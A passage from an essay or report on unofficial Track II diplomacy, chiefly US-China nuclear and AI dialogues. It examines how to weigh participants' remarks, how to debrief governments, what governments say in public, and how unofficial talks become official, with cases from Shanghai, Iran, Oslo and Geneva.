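Sarah Beran is unusual among former officials in openly describing how the Biden White House used unofficial (Track II) dialogues to explore restarting military talks with China. Formal negotiations followed, and NPR reported that Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military talks at their 2023 summit in Woodside, California.

Beran did not say which ideas the White House floated, but a hypothetical example shows the attraction. Suppose an American participant suggests starting with a call between the two defence ministers. A Chinese expert replies that starting with regional commanders would be easier, because a minister's call would look like a concession. The White House has now learned of a likely objection without making an offer that Beijing might have to refuse.

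NPR's account leaves out who raised the ideas and whether the Chinese participants knew where the ideas came from. If they knew, they could have consulted Beijing before replying, which would make the exchange close to an official message. Otherwise, some may have given a casual opinion without realizing the White House would use it. A participant who raises an official's question can avoid this misunderstanding by saying that people in government would be interested in the answer, without naming anyone or promising anything.

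The White House did not have to decide whether a Chinese scholar's reply was a private view or a message from Beijing, because American officials could put the same question to Chinese officials in the formal negotiations. The unofficial reply only had to help the Americans choose what to ask.

It is harder to know how much the dialogues contributed. Beran gave the only public account of this episode, and she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track II dialogues. Two leaders preparing for a summit might have restored the military talks anyway.

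### The Shanghai nuclear talks of 2024

In March 2024 about half a dozen American former officials and scholars met for two days at a Shanghai hotel with Chinese scholars and analysts, including several former army officers. It was the first detailed unofficial discussion of nuclear weapons between the two countries in five years. Torode, Doyle and Chen (2024) first reported the talks for Reuters that June, in *U.S. and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years*. Their main sources were two of the American delegates, David Santoro, who organized the talks, and Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute. The Chinese delegates did not respond to requests for comment, so the only public account of what they said comes from the Americans.

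The Americans said they feared that China might use nuclear weapons, or at least threaten to, if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese replied that they were "absolutely convinced" China could win such a war by conventional means. They also said that China would not use nuclear weapons first and was not seeking as many as the United States. Santoro summed up their position as "business as usual, you guys are exaggerating".

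The Americans had asked what China would do if it were losing, so the Chinese reassurance that it would not lose did not answer the question. The Pentagon had concluded the previous October that China would consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional defeat over Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule. That conclusion could be right even if a Chinese officer sincerely expected to win a conventional war.

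A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that the department had known about the meeting but had not taken part. The spokesperson said Track II talks could be "beneficial" but could not replace formal negotiations, which need people who can speak with authority on subjects that the Chinese government keeps within small circles. The spokesperson added that Beijing's refusal to discuss its nuclear build-up in substance raised questions about its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Reuters quoted no official who said the assurances had changed Washington's view.

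The official record gave Washington good reason for caution. The two governments held a round of nuclear talks in November 2023, and by May 2024 China had still not responded to the American proposals for reducing risks. If Beijing had wanted to reassure Washington about Taiwan, it could have done so in that reply. The delegates in Shanghai also avoided specifics about China's nuclear modernization, a subject on which the Americans could have checked their claims.

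Earlier Chinese assurances about the size of the country's nuclear arsenal did not hold. After the 2008 review, Chinese participants explained that Party leaders preferred better weapons to many more of them, because a large increase would not fit with China's "peaceful rise". In 2012 some Chinese experts told a group of younger American specialists that China would not build a large nuclear force. In 2023 the Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. The Chinese experts may have described the policy of 2008 or 2012 correctly, but not known when it changed or had no say in the change.

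The Reuters story shows how easily people lose track of who represents whom. It calls the Chinese delegates "Beijing's representatives" and says half a dozen delegates "represented" Washington, although the State Department had stayed away. Santoro told Reuters that a report on the discussions was being written for the US government. The Chinese delegates therefore had good reason to assume that anything they said would reach Washington, and they may have chosen their words for officials there rather than for the Americans across the table.

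### How much is one remark worth?

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, can help interpret remarks like these. In a made-up example, an American listener believes there is a 30% chance that a rival government would accept X, a limit on AI. A participant from that country then says, "We would accept X."

A freelancer might say that the government would accept X 60% of the time when this is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Freelancers are sometimes wrong because they guess, hope or rely on old gossip. If the government would accept X in 30 of 100 such situations, the freelancer says so in 18 of those 30. The freelancer also says so in 21 of the 70 situations where the government would reject X. The listener therefore hears the remark 39 times, and it is true in 18 of them, or 46%.

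In words, Bayes' rule says that the probability of a claim after hearing it is the share of all the occasions on which you would hear it when it is also true. In symbols, A means that the government would accept X, and S means that the speaker says it would:

$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(S \mid A)\,P(A) + P(S \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}$$

P(A) is the probability the listener gave A before hearing the remark, here 30%. P(S | A) is the chance of hearing the remark if A is true, and P(S | not A) is the chance of hearing it if A is false. For the freelancer, this gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.21), or 46%.

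| Who says "we would accept X" | Chance of hearing it if true | Chance of hearing it if false | Belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A freelancer | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| A reliable messenger | 70% | 10% | 75% |
| A messenger told to mislead | 70% | 60% | 33% |
| Two independent freelancers | 36% | 9% | 63% |
| Two people reading from one brief | 60% | 30% | 46% |

The ratio between the two middle columns determines how far the listener's belief should move. A reliable messenger is seven times as likely to make the remark when it is true as when it is false, while the freelancer is only twice as likely. The misleading messenger's ratio is barely above one, so the listener's belief should hardly move, however well connected the speaker is. A close tie to government therefore makes a speaker more informative only if the government is using that speaker honestly.

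A listener who thinks the three kinds of speaker are equally likely should end up at 46%, the same as for a known freelancer. Learning more about the speaker could raise the figure to as much as 75% or lower it to as little as 33%, so it is worth some effort.

A second speaker adds evidence only if the two reached their opinions separately. If two independent freelancers each have a 60% chance of making the remark when it is true and a 30% chance when it is false, the chance that both make it is 36% if it is true and 9% if it is false. Hearing it from both raises the listener's belief to 63%. If both are reading from one brief, the second adds nothing. If the listener thinks it equally likely that they are independent or share a brief, hearing both raises the belief to about 51%. This is a practical problem when listening to a delegation that met beforehand to coordinate its remarks, as Chinese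 delegations often did at the nuclear talks and American ones could too.

The Shanghai assurances look weak by this measure. Chinese delegates would almost certainly repeat their country's no-first-use policy whether or not the army had other plans. If they would repeat it 95% of the time when the policy is firm and 90% of the time when it isn't, a listener who was 50% confident that the policy is firm should become only 51% confident after hearing them.

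A remark that departs from the official line can be stronger evidence than one that repeats it. In 2012 one Chinese expert hinted that China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first might not hold if, for instance, a conventional attack threatened its ability to retaliate. Few Chinese experts would say this to Americans by accident, but one might say it on the government's behalf, since doubt about the promise could make the United States more careful about attacking. A surprising remark is therefore strong evidence only if the listener can rule out a motive for planting it.

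The arithmetic is only as accurate as the numbers used, and nobody knows how often a particular scholar would say something false. It is useful because it makes the listener consider that the remark might be false. People tend to ask whether a remark fits what they already think, and forget to ask how likely they would be to hear it if they were wrong.

### Questions a listener can ask

Most of the useful questions are ones that a polite guest could ask over dinner.

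- "Who is 'we'?" This is the simplest question, and it separates a company's position from a country's.
- "Is that your own view, or how you think the ministry sees it?" The speaker may not answer honestly, but people who will meet again in six months have some reason not to mislead each other.
- "When did you last talk about this with someone who works on it?" An honest description of official thinking from before the last summit may no longer be accurate.
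- "Who at home would object, and why?" Someone who knows the debate can usually explain the other side of it, while someone who has memorized a talking point will probably just repeat it.
- "Would you mind if I passed that on to people in my government, without your name?" A messenger will be pleased. A freelancer may take the chance to add some caveats.

Listeners also have to ask whether two people who agreed had prepared together, whether the speaker has been right before, and whether an official could say the same thing through a formal channel and, if so, why none has. This was easier in the nuclear dialogue, because many of the same people met about twice a year and could compare what they heard with earlier remarks. Santoro and Gromoll found that they could eventually tell when the Chinese side was more confident, angry or confused than usual. Even rehearsed remarks are informative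 when they change, since a new complaint that appears in every speech suggests that someone in Beijing has added it to the brief.

These questions are best asked in private. A Chinese scholar who is asked in front of colleagues whether an opinion came from the ministry has no safe answer, because "yes" exposes the ministry and "no" may sound disloyal. An American who depends on a Pentagon grant might also be uncomfortable with the question. If the speaker changes the subject, the listener should drop the question and record the remark as an opinion of unknown origin.

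## Reporting to governments after a meeting

A listener's notes from an unofficial meeting usually reach an official eventually. A debrief is a spoken or written report to officials on what a meeting produced. It can be a phone call from one participant or a paper that two delegations have argued over for weeks.

In May 1988 the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky spent a day in Beijing discussing nuclear arms control with about 30 Chinese scientists, some of whom had designed China's bombs. He chaired the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which is not part of the government, and had come to propose a regular dialogue. He arranged to debrief the US ambassador, Winston Lord, the day after the meeting, according to *Controlled Exchanges* by the historian Zuoyue Wang (2019).

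### Who reports, to whom and how soon

A convener can give both governments an identical report, which is the fairest arrangement, but may not know what either ministry wants to know. A delegation head probably knows this, but has some reason to make the delegation sound effective. If ten Americans each report alone, Washington may get ten different accounts of the meeting, though an official who hears three of them separately can check whether they agree.

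Panofsky's committee routinely kept US officials "fully informed" about its plans and discussions. In September 1988, a month before the committee returned to Beijing for its first formal meeting with a Chinese group, the delegation spent a day preparing in Washington, where State Department staff briefed it on how China made security policy. Lord then warned Panofsky that the Chinese might fill the time with prepared papers, and suggested chairing the meeting so as to prevent this. By the time of the talks, the Americans presumably had a good idea of what their government would ask them afterwards.

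The Chinese scientists reported faster. Hu Side, a nuclear weapons scientist in the group, recalled in 2012 that every night they told Zhu Guangya, a senior official in China's nuclear weapons programme, what had happened. Zhu would then suggest questions to ask and opinions to express. At the closing banquet, Panofsky gave Zhu a short account of the talks, but Zhu did not seem interested in the details.

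A nightly debrief lets a government follow the talks closely, but it also makes the talks more official. Participants find it hard to distinguish a suggestion from an instruction when it comes from the head of their own programme. Conveners who want participants to think for themselves should ask both delegations to report only after the meeting ends.

An oral debrief within a week can convey details that people soon forget, such as who seemed irritated and which question produced a long silence. A written note can follow a week or two later. It should go to every office that received notice of the meeting, and to the embassy if the meeting was abroad.

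A text that both sides must agree on takes longer to finish. The consensus text from the October 2025 digital economy talks, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, mentions a TikTok deal that came later, so someone was still editing the text after the talks ended. The finished text therefore could not have reached Presidents Trump and Xi before they met in South Korea on the last day of the talks.

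Agreeing a common text before reporting to governments stops either delegation from quietly making the other's statements sound better than they were, but the text tends to leave out awkward points. It usually makes sense for each delegation to debrief its own government orally in the first week and for the two to agree a common text later, as long as each knows that the other is also talking to its government.

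### What to put in and what to leave out

Officials want to know what the other government could not accept, whether its tone has changed, whose opinion counts there, and whether anyone had an idea they can use. Official talks do not always provide this information. After the US-China nuclear talks of November 2023, a senior American official complained that Washington had learned nothing new, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

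Santoro and Gromoll report that the American sponsors of the long-running unofficial nuclear dialogue wanted to know which subjects the Chinese would discuss, which they avoided, and why. Attendance was also informative, since the Chinese sent less senior people to the last sessions in Hawaii and nobody from the army's rocket force came to the final one.

A change in a government's position is probably the most valuable thing to report. China's official line in 1988 was that it would join arms control talks only after the superpowers made deep cuts and stopped testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. During the October meeting, Chinese participants told Panofsky's group in several private conversations that Beijing had significantly softened these conditions. A good debrief would include what they said and that they said it in private, because an official needs both to decide how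 seriously to take it.

Participants can report some useful information without repeating anyone's remarks. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed war games for the AI dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, noticed that the Americans and the Chinese proposed different scenarios. She said in the Brookings Institution's *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the difference showed what each side considered most dangerous. Participants could give a ministry a list of the scenarios each side proposed without identifying any individual.

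Participants should leave out names and any description that would identify someone. They should also leave out who contradicted their own government, who seemed unhappy at work, and technical details that would help someone attack a system. They can include guesses about motives if they label them as guesses. They should put their own policy advice on a separate page, because officials may otherwise mistake it for something the other side wants.

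### The US-Iran dialogue, 2002 to 2008

The most complete public account of how participants reported back comes from the US-Iran dialogue organized by the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation, and the United Nations Association of the USA (UNA-USA). The two countries had not had diplomatic relations since 1980.

Preparation for the talks took a year. Slim writes that President Bush's "axis of evil" speech in January 2002 and a statement to the Iranian people that July delayed the first meeting until December. The Iranians wanted UNA-USA as an organizer because it gave the talks a multilateral setting, and a Swedish peace research institute served as neutral host. Each side chose its own team, and the Iranians asked the Americans not to include Iranian-Americans.

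The group met four times in its first nine months and less often after that, with a 14-month gap starting in January 2004. A core of people from each side came to all 14 meetings. Participants began each meeting by discussing politics in the two countries, then bilateral relations and regional issues such as Iraq, terrorism and Iran's nuclear programme. They ended by choosing agenda items for the next meeting.

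Each meeting produced a detailed report, which the organizers did not publish, and the two sides then informed their governments separately. The Americans, several of them experienced former diplomats, briefed their contacts in the administration and Congress, who often had questions. The participants discussed these questions, and the next debrief was more useful because it answered them.

The Iranians were mostly academics with good connections to President Khatami's government. They said in interviews that their internal reports went to senior officials in Tehran, including the president, the foreign minister and the office of the Supreme Leader. The American organizers also briefed Iran's UN ambassador, so Tehran could compare their account with the Iranian one.

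At first the Iranians were very reluctant to put anything on paper, but at the fifth meeting one of them proposed a joint paper for both governments. Drafting lasted until August 2005. The paper described where Iran and the United States disagreed and where they might work together, and set out a framework for diplomacy modelled on the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué between the United States and China. Selected policymakers received it in English and Farsi, and the Americans discussed it with senior State Department officials on 1 September.

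Mahmoud Ahmadinejad took office as Iran's president in the same month that the group approved the text, and the Iranian participants lost much of their access to the government. They tried and failed to recruit prominent conservatives. The new government also resisted American requests to add people with direct connections to it. The Americans kept their access in Washington, and nearly all of them were invited to meet Ahmadinejad when he visited New York, so they may have had easier access to him than the Iranian participants did.

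In September 2007 Iran's foreign minister told the organizers that Tehran was suspending all Track II activities while it reviewed its strategy towards the United States. Two small meetings followed, the last in February 2008.

Participants credited the dialogue with building trust and showing the Americans that Iran had several competing centres of power. One American said that US officials had expected the Iranian government to collapse, and that the group convinced key people it was there to stay. The people Slim interviewed also named four limits:

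- Hardliners in both capitals opposed contact.
- There were no official talks that the dialogue could feed into.
- The American team had more diplomatic experience, a wider range of political views and better access to decision makers.
- The dialogue had no links to other kinds of contact between the two countries.

Slim was a senior adviser at the fund that paid for the dialogue, and relied on meeting reports and 11 interviews with participants, former US officials and Iran specialists. Participants who spent six years on the dialogue may remember officials as more attentive than they were. The list of readers in Tehran is also based on what the Iranian participants said. The account of who briefed whom is easier to trust than the claims of influence, and Slim acknowledges that reporting on the Iranian side broke down badly after 2005.

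### One remark, three records

The notes behind a debrief can be very detailed. Panofsky's committee met Soviet scientists in Washington for three days in April 1986, and the National Academy of Sciences (1986) kept minutes that name the speaker of each remark. The minutes are marked "privileged" and had reached page 26 by the start of the second day.

A debrief could mislead a government if it left out who had said what. Panofsky asked whether Moscow wanted to ban all cruise missiles or find a way to tell the nuclear ones from the rest. Kokoshin, a Soviet participant, replied that he personally favored banning them all. Another speaker had just described the official position as a ban on nuclear-armed cruise missiles only. A debrief stating that "the Soviets want to ban all cruise missiles" would therefore have been wrong. Attributing the view to Kokoshin would have been accurate, but could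 have caused him trouble at home if the debrief leaked.

The same choice would come up at the invented Geneva meeting on AI-enabled cyber incidents. Suppose one of the two Chinese engineers says, "If an American company warned us directly, we would wait two days for our regulator before answering. If the warning came through the regulator, we would answer the same afternoon." The table shows three ways to record this remark.

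| Record | Wording | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributed quotation | The engineer's name and company, followed by her exact words | Her protection, and probably her frankness at the next meeting |
| Unattributed view | "One Chinese participant thought a company would take two days to answer a direct warning, but could answer the same day if the regulator passed it on." | The fact that the speaker does this work, and that she was describing only her own company |
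| Line in a joint summary | "Participants agreed that good communication between companies and regulators is important." | The two days, the reason for them, the country, and the idea of using the regulator |

The unattributed view is best shared in a private debrief. An official would find it more convincing if it were attributed to "one Chinese participant from industry", but only two of the Chinese participants work for a company, so that description would almost identify the speaker. The convener could ask her in private whether she minds being described that way.

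The joint line would also be much better as "A warning may get a faster answer if it also goes through the national regulator," which keeps the useful idea without embarrassing anyone. Joint summaries can be vague because the two sides disagree, or just because the participants are tired and in a hurry to leave.

A summary can also name institutions instead of people. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Eighth US China Conference* (2016) lists the US State and Energy Departments, the National Security Council and two Chinese ministries among those present. Such a list shows readers how close the participants were to government, but if an agency sends only one person, naming the agency is much the same as naming the person.

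### What the AI dialogues report

The texts that AI dialogues publish are partly reports to governments, but the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue published nothing for its first few years. Chris Meserole, one of its founders, thinks this helped the participants trust each other. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other, some of them on how AI systems can fail. Either government would have found the memos interesting, but it isn't public whether either received them.

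In early 2024, shortly before the first official US-China AI talks, the organizers addressed both governments in a Brookings Institution article, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The article lists understandings the two teams shared, including that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, without attributing them to individuals. It also suggests topics for the officials, such as AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids, and what to do when a deepfake video from one country begins to circulate in the other.

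An article about such a meeting leaves out most of what an official would ask about in a private debrief, including which points were hard to agree on and who resisted them.

Neither Brookings account describes private briefings. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden, so Washington would have had little trouble finding out what happened. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua said that more than 20 Chinese experts contribute to the project and hold their own meetings, though not all of them attend each round. Many more people in China therefore hear about the talks than attend them.

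The National Committee's consensus text is more revealing in places because it attributes some admissions to one side or the other. The Americans recognized that China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, affect the US chip and defence industries. The Chinese acknowledged that retaliating with such controls could cost China market share. A trade negotiator could use either statement. The passages on AI are mostly joint. One quite practical passage suggests that the two countries make their methods of testing AI systems compatible, as a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards.

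*Forum on Asia Pacific-Security's Track II Dialogues* (2026), the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's recap of talks held that May, is at the other extreme. An official who reads it learns that Americans and Chinese discussed frameworks for global AI governance, but not what anyone thought of them. The organizers have promised a fuller report.

The organizers of the older nuclear dialogue published some of their reports but not others. Pacific Forum's *The Tenth China-US Dialogue on Strategic Nuclear Dynamics* (2016) gives key findings from two days of off-the-record talks in Beijing. More than 70 people took part in that round, and any of them could have passed a frank remark to a ministry, regardless of what the organizers wrote.

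AI dialogues may well produce private reports too, but there is little public evidence of them. For instance, British officials reportedly knew in advance about the 2023 company talks in Geneva, but what they heard afterwards does not seem to be public.

Participants can also publish without a joint decision by the group, as three Americans from the Iran dialogue did in 2008 and 2009 with articles about the nuclear dispute. Slim thinks anyone considering this should first ask whether the time is right, where to publish and what to disclose. They should also show the other delegation a draft, since its members may have to explain the article at home.

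### Overselling, spying and lost reports

Reporting becomes unequal when one government stops listening, as Tehran largely did after 2005. The briefings for Iran's UN ambassador can only partly have made up for this, because a government will give less weight to a foreigner's account than to one from its own citizens. A convener who notices the same imbalance in an AI dialogue should ask the participants with less access to their government whom they last briefed, and consider inviting someone with better access.

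Conveners and participants also oversell their meetings, because conveners need money and access and participants like to feel that the trip was worthwhile. At the Brookings event in January 2025, Kahl noted with pride that Biden and Xi had endorsed human control over nuclear launch decisions two months earlier, a principle the dialogue's participants had also agreed on. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the dialogue, went further and traced the progress to the glossary of AI terms that the two teams had published, which probably overstates the glossary's influence.

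Overstating the other side's position does more harm in a private debrief, where nobody from that side can object. If an American participant tells the Treasury that "the Chinese are ready for a six-hour deadline", and officials later learn that only one Chinese scholar liked the idea, they will discount the next report. Bringing a second participant to the debrief helps, especially one who was less impressed by the meeting.

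Some debriefs come uncomfortably close to intelligence collection. An official can reasonably ask whose opinion counts in Beijing, but not which Chinese participant is in debt or at odds with a boss. Participants should refuse to collect information about individuals. An official's question about policy can go to the whole group, as Washington's did in the invented Geneva case.

Government money makes the suspicion harder to dispel. When the Chinese scientists asked in 1988 who paid for Panofsky's committee, he could answer that it relied entirely on private foundations and accumulated funds. CBRNE Central, a trade news site, later reported that the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency planned to pay the Academy for up to three dialogues a year with Russian and Chinese scientists. The agency's stated aims were technical cooperation and confidence-building, but a Chinese scientist at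 such a meeting could reasonably wonder what the agency expected in return.

Finally, a report can be lost when the people who read it leave office. Something similar happened to the joint US-Iran paper within weeks. The American participants guarded against this at home by briefing both presidential campaigns, so that they would have a contact in the next administration whoever won. The National Committee's text recommends contact points that survive political transitions in both countries. A convener can do this by giving each report to a career official as well as a political appointee, and offering to repeat the briefing when either is replaced.

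### Announcing the debrief

At their first meeting, Panofsky told the Chinese scientists about the debriefs. He said the talks would be completely private, with no joint statements or public reports, but would also be "an open channel to the governments". One of the Chinese scientists worried that scientists who took government money would not be speaking independently. Panofsky replied that the two sides' situations were bound to differ, and that informal discussions they could brief to governments would still be worth having.

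The Soviet leadership knew from the start that the Americans on the committee meant to pass recommendations to their own government without much publicity. The Soviet Academy of Sciences told the Communist Party's Central Committee this in December 1980, according to a file in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016). The party leadership approved preliminary talks anyway, and told the Academy to submit its delegation's names and instructions for confirmation. The prospect of being reported to Washington may have been part of the talks' appeal to Moscow.

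Announcing debriefs makes participants more careful. Someone who was about to criticize a minister may decide not to, and a delegation may spend more time on messages for the other government. But most participants in US-China talks already assume that governments will hear what they say. They learn from the announcement what the reports will contain, which is harder to guess. Announcing debriefs also protects participants who report, because colleagues who later discover a secret debrief may think they are informers.

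Once everyone at a meeting knows that participants will report to their governments, a speaker can use the debrief openly. *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, by Saunders, Diamond and colleagues, recounts an unofficial dialogue in January 1994, during Tajikistan's civil war. Government supporters spent two days questioning opposition members about their political platform, then announced, "We will report this to our government", and said they saw a basis for negotiation. The opposition therefore knew what the government would hear. The group later wrote joint memoranda and sent them to both negotiating teams, the UN mediator and the US government.

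At the invented Geneva meeting, the chair could open by saying something like, "Both delegations will brief their governments. They may describe ideas and disagreements, but not who expressed them. If you want a remark left out altogether, please tell us before you make it."

Nobody can enforce a request to leave a remark out of a report, and that remark may be the first one a listener remembers. Participants should share anything that could lose them a job or a passport only with people they know well, or not at all. The request is more useful for ordinary embarrassments, such as an engineer's admission that her company has never tested its emergency contact list.

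## What governments say in public, and how talks become official

A government that has been told privately about an unofficial meeting may still have to respond publicly, usually because a journalist has found out. It can decline to comment, say that it knew about the meeting but took no part, disown it, or welcome it. Suppose a reporter learns of the invented Geneva meeting on AI-enabled cyber incidents and calls the State Department.

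| Answer | What a spokesperson might say | What Beijing can conclude | What Americans may think |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No comment | "We don't discuss private meetings." | Very little, if the department always answers this way | There may be something to hide. |
| Aware but not involved | "We knew about it. No US official took part." | Washington did not mind much, and will probably hear what people said. | The government is informed, and nobody negotiated in secret. |
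| Disavowal | "We did not ask these people to go, and they do not speak for us." | Beijing should check any American proposal from the meeting with an official. | The government has conceded nothing. |
| Welcome | "We welcome expert discussion of these risks." | Washington is open to the subject, though perhaps not to any particular idea. | The government favours talking to China, which its critics may attack. |

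"No comment" protects a government only if its spokespeople say it about every rumour, true or false. If they deny false rumours and decline to comment on true ones, foreign embassies soon learn to treat "no comment" as confirmation.

Governments also decline to comment on official talks. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported on 4 September that Washington and Beijing were planning official AI talks for the middle of the month. The White House declined to comment, and a Treasury spokesperson said the two sides "may meet in October". They met on 20 September. The plans were still changing when the spokesperson spoke, so the answer may have been honest, but anyone who relied on it would have expected the talks in the wrong month.

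When a government is asked about unofficial talks, the best answer is often that it was aware of them but not involved, because this is often true. The State Department said something similar after the Shanghai nuclear talks of 2024, and also criticized Beijing. A government can respond more warmly by welcoming discussion of the subject without endorsing the meeting itself, as the Chinese embassy in London did after the 2023 company talks in Geneva.

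### George Shultz changes his mind

George Shultz, US secretary of state from 1982 to 1989, was often wary of Track II while in office. He recalls in *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that he worried it would obstruct official diplomacy and confuse other countries about the US position. More than once he told his officials to inform a foreign government "in no uncertain terms" that Washington had nothing to do with an initiative and did not endorse it.

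The messages Shultz describes went to foreign governments and may never have reached the press. A quiet disavowal deals with the main danger, that the other government will mistake a private idea for an American offer. A public disavowal also reassures people at home, but it can harm participants who did nothing wrong, because their colleagues may start to think they were caught acting without permission.

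After leaving office, Shultz took part in some unofficial talks himself. In 2011 he sponsored a meeting of the Ottawa Dialogue at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, where retired senior Indians and Pakistanis discussed their countries' nuclear relationship. He found the discussions tough, "even brutal at times", but productive, and noticed that participants wanted to explore ideas they could not explore in office. He came to think that good Track II complements official diplomacy by taking up subjects that officials cannot.

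Shultz was not a neutral judge when he introduced Peter Jones's book, because he had encouraged Jones to write it. He still believed that some projects had overstepped and done damage, and he attributed his change of mind partly to no longer having to manage foreign policy from day to day. A secretary of state in the middle of a negotiation has to deal with any confusion that private talks cause, while a retired one mostly sees the ideas. Serving officials may therefore continue to react as Shultz first did, however good the talks are. Ryan Hass told Brookings that he had met scepticism about Track II both in government and since leaving it.

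### The meeting with Sergei Lavrov, 2023

In April 2023, during the war in Ukraine, three Americans met Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, in New York. They were Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, and two former White House officials, Charles Kupchan and Thomas Graham. NBC News, which reported the meeting that July, said that the Biden administration knew about the discussions but had not directed them, and that participants briefed the National Security Council afterwards.

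The White House responded that it had not asked anyone to open a back channel, did not want one and was not passing messages through other people. It also repeated its promise to decide nothing about Ukraine without Ukraine.

The response is consistent with NBC's report, since a government can know about a meeting and receive a debrief without having sent anyone. But it was probably meant more for Kyiv and American voters than for Moscow. Lavrov could have asked his visitors whom they spoke for, while Ukrainians read about the meeting three months later and had reason to fear a deal at their expense. Allies could react the same way to unofficial AI talks. If American and Chinese experts discussed limits on military AI, Japan might want to know that nobody had bargained over its defence.

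A government running a real back channel would also disavow it, so Moscow could not have learned much from the White House's disavowal alone. It could learn more by waiting to see whether any official took up what the three Americans had said.

### What deniability costs

Deniability is central to R. David Edelman's case for Track II talks. He argues that governments can adopt the ideas they like and drop the rest, so they lose nothing when an idea fails.

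For the same reason, a refusal can do little diplomatic damage. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that a Chinese think tank asked for access and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. If the Chinese government had made the same request to Washington, the refusal could easily have become a diplomatic dispute. There is no public evidence that Beijing was behind the think tank's request, and if it was, it could have denied involvement.

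But a message that a government can deny is also worth less to the recipient, because the sender risks less by bluffing too. A made-up example shows how the two effects work together. An honest government wants to find out whether its rival would accept a six-hour deadline for cyber warnings. The answer is worth 10 points to it, but it would lose 20 at home if opponents could prove it had raised the idea. A dishonest government would gain 10 points by making its rival believe in a deadline it doesn't intend to keep, and would lose 50 if the rival could prove the deception.

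If p is the chance that others can trace the message to the government, g the gain from sending it and c the cost of being found out, then sending it pays when

$$g > p \times c$$

The honest government therefore speaks when p is below 10/20, or 50%, and the dishonest one when p is below 10/50, or 20%.

| Chance of tracing the message | Honest government | Dishonest government | What a listener learns |
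| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Expects to lose 12, so stays silent | Expects to lose 30, so stays silent | Nothing, because nobody speaks |
| 30% | Expects to lose 6, so speaks | Expects to lose 15, so stays silent | The message is probably sincere |
| 10% | Expects to lose 2, so speaks | Expects to lose 5, so speaks | The message could be either |

In this example, partial deniability is more useful to the listener than total deniability. A serving official who raises the deadline in a personal capacity is easier to trace than a professor, and so more believable. But this result depends on the numbers. If an honest government would lose 60 points at home by making an overture, it would speak only when p was below about 17%, and at that level a dishonest government would speak too. An American president whose supporters regard any talk of AI limits with China as surrender may be in a similar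 position.

Governments can get around this problem by testing an idea where they can deny it and then repeating it on the record, as the Biden White House did with the military talks.

### Oslo, 1993

The Israeli-Palestinian talks in Norway are the classic case of a government gradually taking over unofficial talks. In January 1993 two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, began meeting Ahmed Qurei, a senior official of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Israel did not recognize the PLO and had only just repealed a law against contact with it. Israel's deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, knew about the meetings, but the government could easily have disowned the two academics.

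By the spring the group had drafted a declaration of principles. In May Israel sent Uri Savir, the top civil servant in its foreign ministry, and in June it added Joel Singer, a lawyer. Hirschfeld and Pundak stayed but no longer led the Israeli side. Qurei could now get answers that carried the Israeli government's authority. He also faced harder bargaining, because Singer questioned the Palestinians at length about the draft's meaning and reopened parts of it. The two sides initialled an agreement in August and signed it in Washington on 13 September.

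In the terms used here, the talks became a back channel when Savir arrived. Before that, only the Israeli side was unofficial. The Israeli academics could explore ideas freely because they could not commit Israel to anything, so their draft was only a starting point. By sending officials one at a time, Israel could find out whether Qurei spoke for the PLO's leaders before it risked anyone senior. The PLO could treat each arrival as evidence that Israel was serious, because Israel would find it much harder to disown an official like Savir than an academic.

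### From Woodside to Geneva, 2023 to 2024

No government is publicly known to have taken over an AI dialogue in this way. Official US-China talks on AI began with agreements between presidents, and the unofficial dialogues continued alongside them.

At their summit in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi recognized the need for official talks on AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report on the website of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes the results as modest. By the time of the summit, Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing AI for four years, and company staff had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice that year. Both governments could therefore ask participants about the other side's concerns, though there is no public evidence that either president got the idea for official talks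 from them.

The first official meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The organizers of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had published their list of suggested topics earlier that year, but Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and says that the two sides arrived with different expectations of both the agenda and the outcome.

The official summaries support this. According to Geopolitechs, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry, including controls on chip exports. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no projects. Both described the talks as constructive, as governments tend to do when talks haven't broken down.

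Accounts of what went wrong conflict. MacCarthy and Schonander think that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials who drew the discussion towards trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the channel lapsed mainly because both sides relied on generalists who could neither evaluate advanced AI models nor make decisions about them. Both accounts may be partly right, because Chhabra and Center specialized in technology policy and so had more technical expertise than a diplomat from the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, but less than someone who tests AI models.

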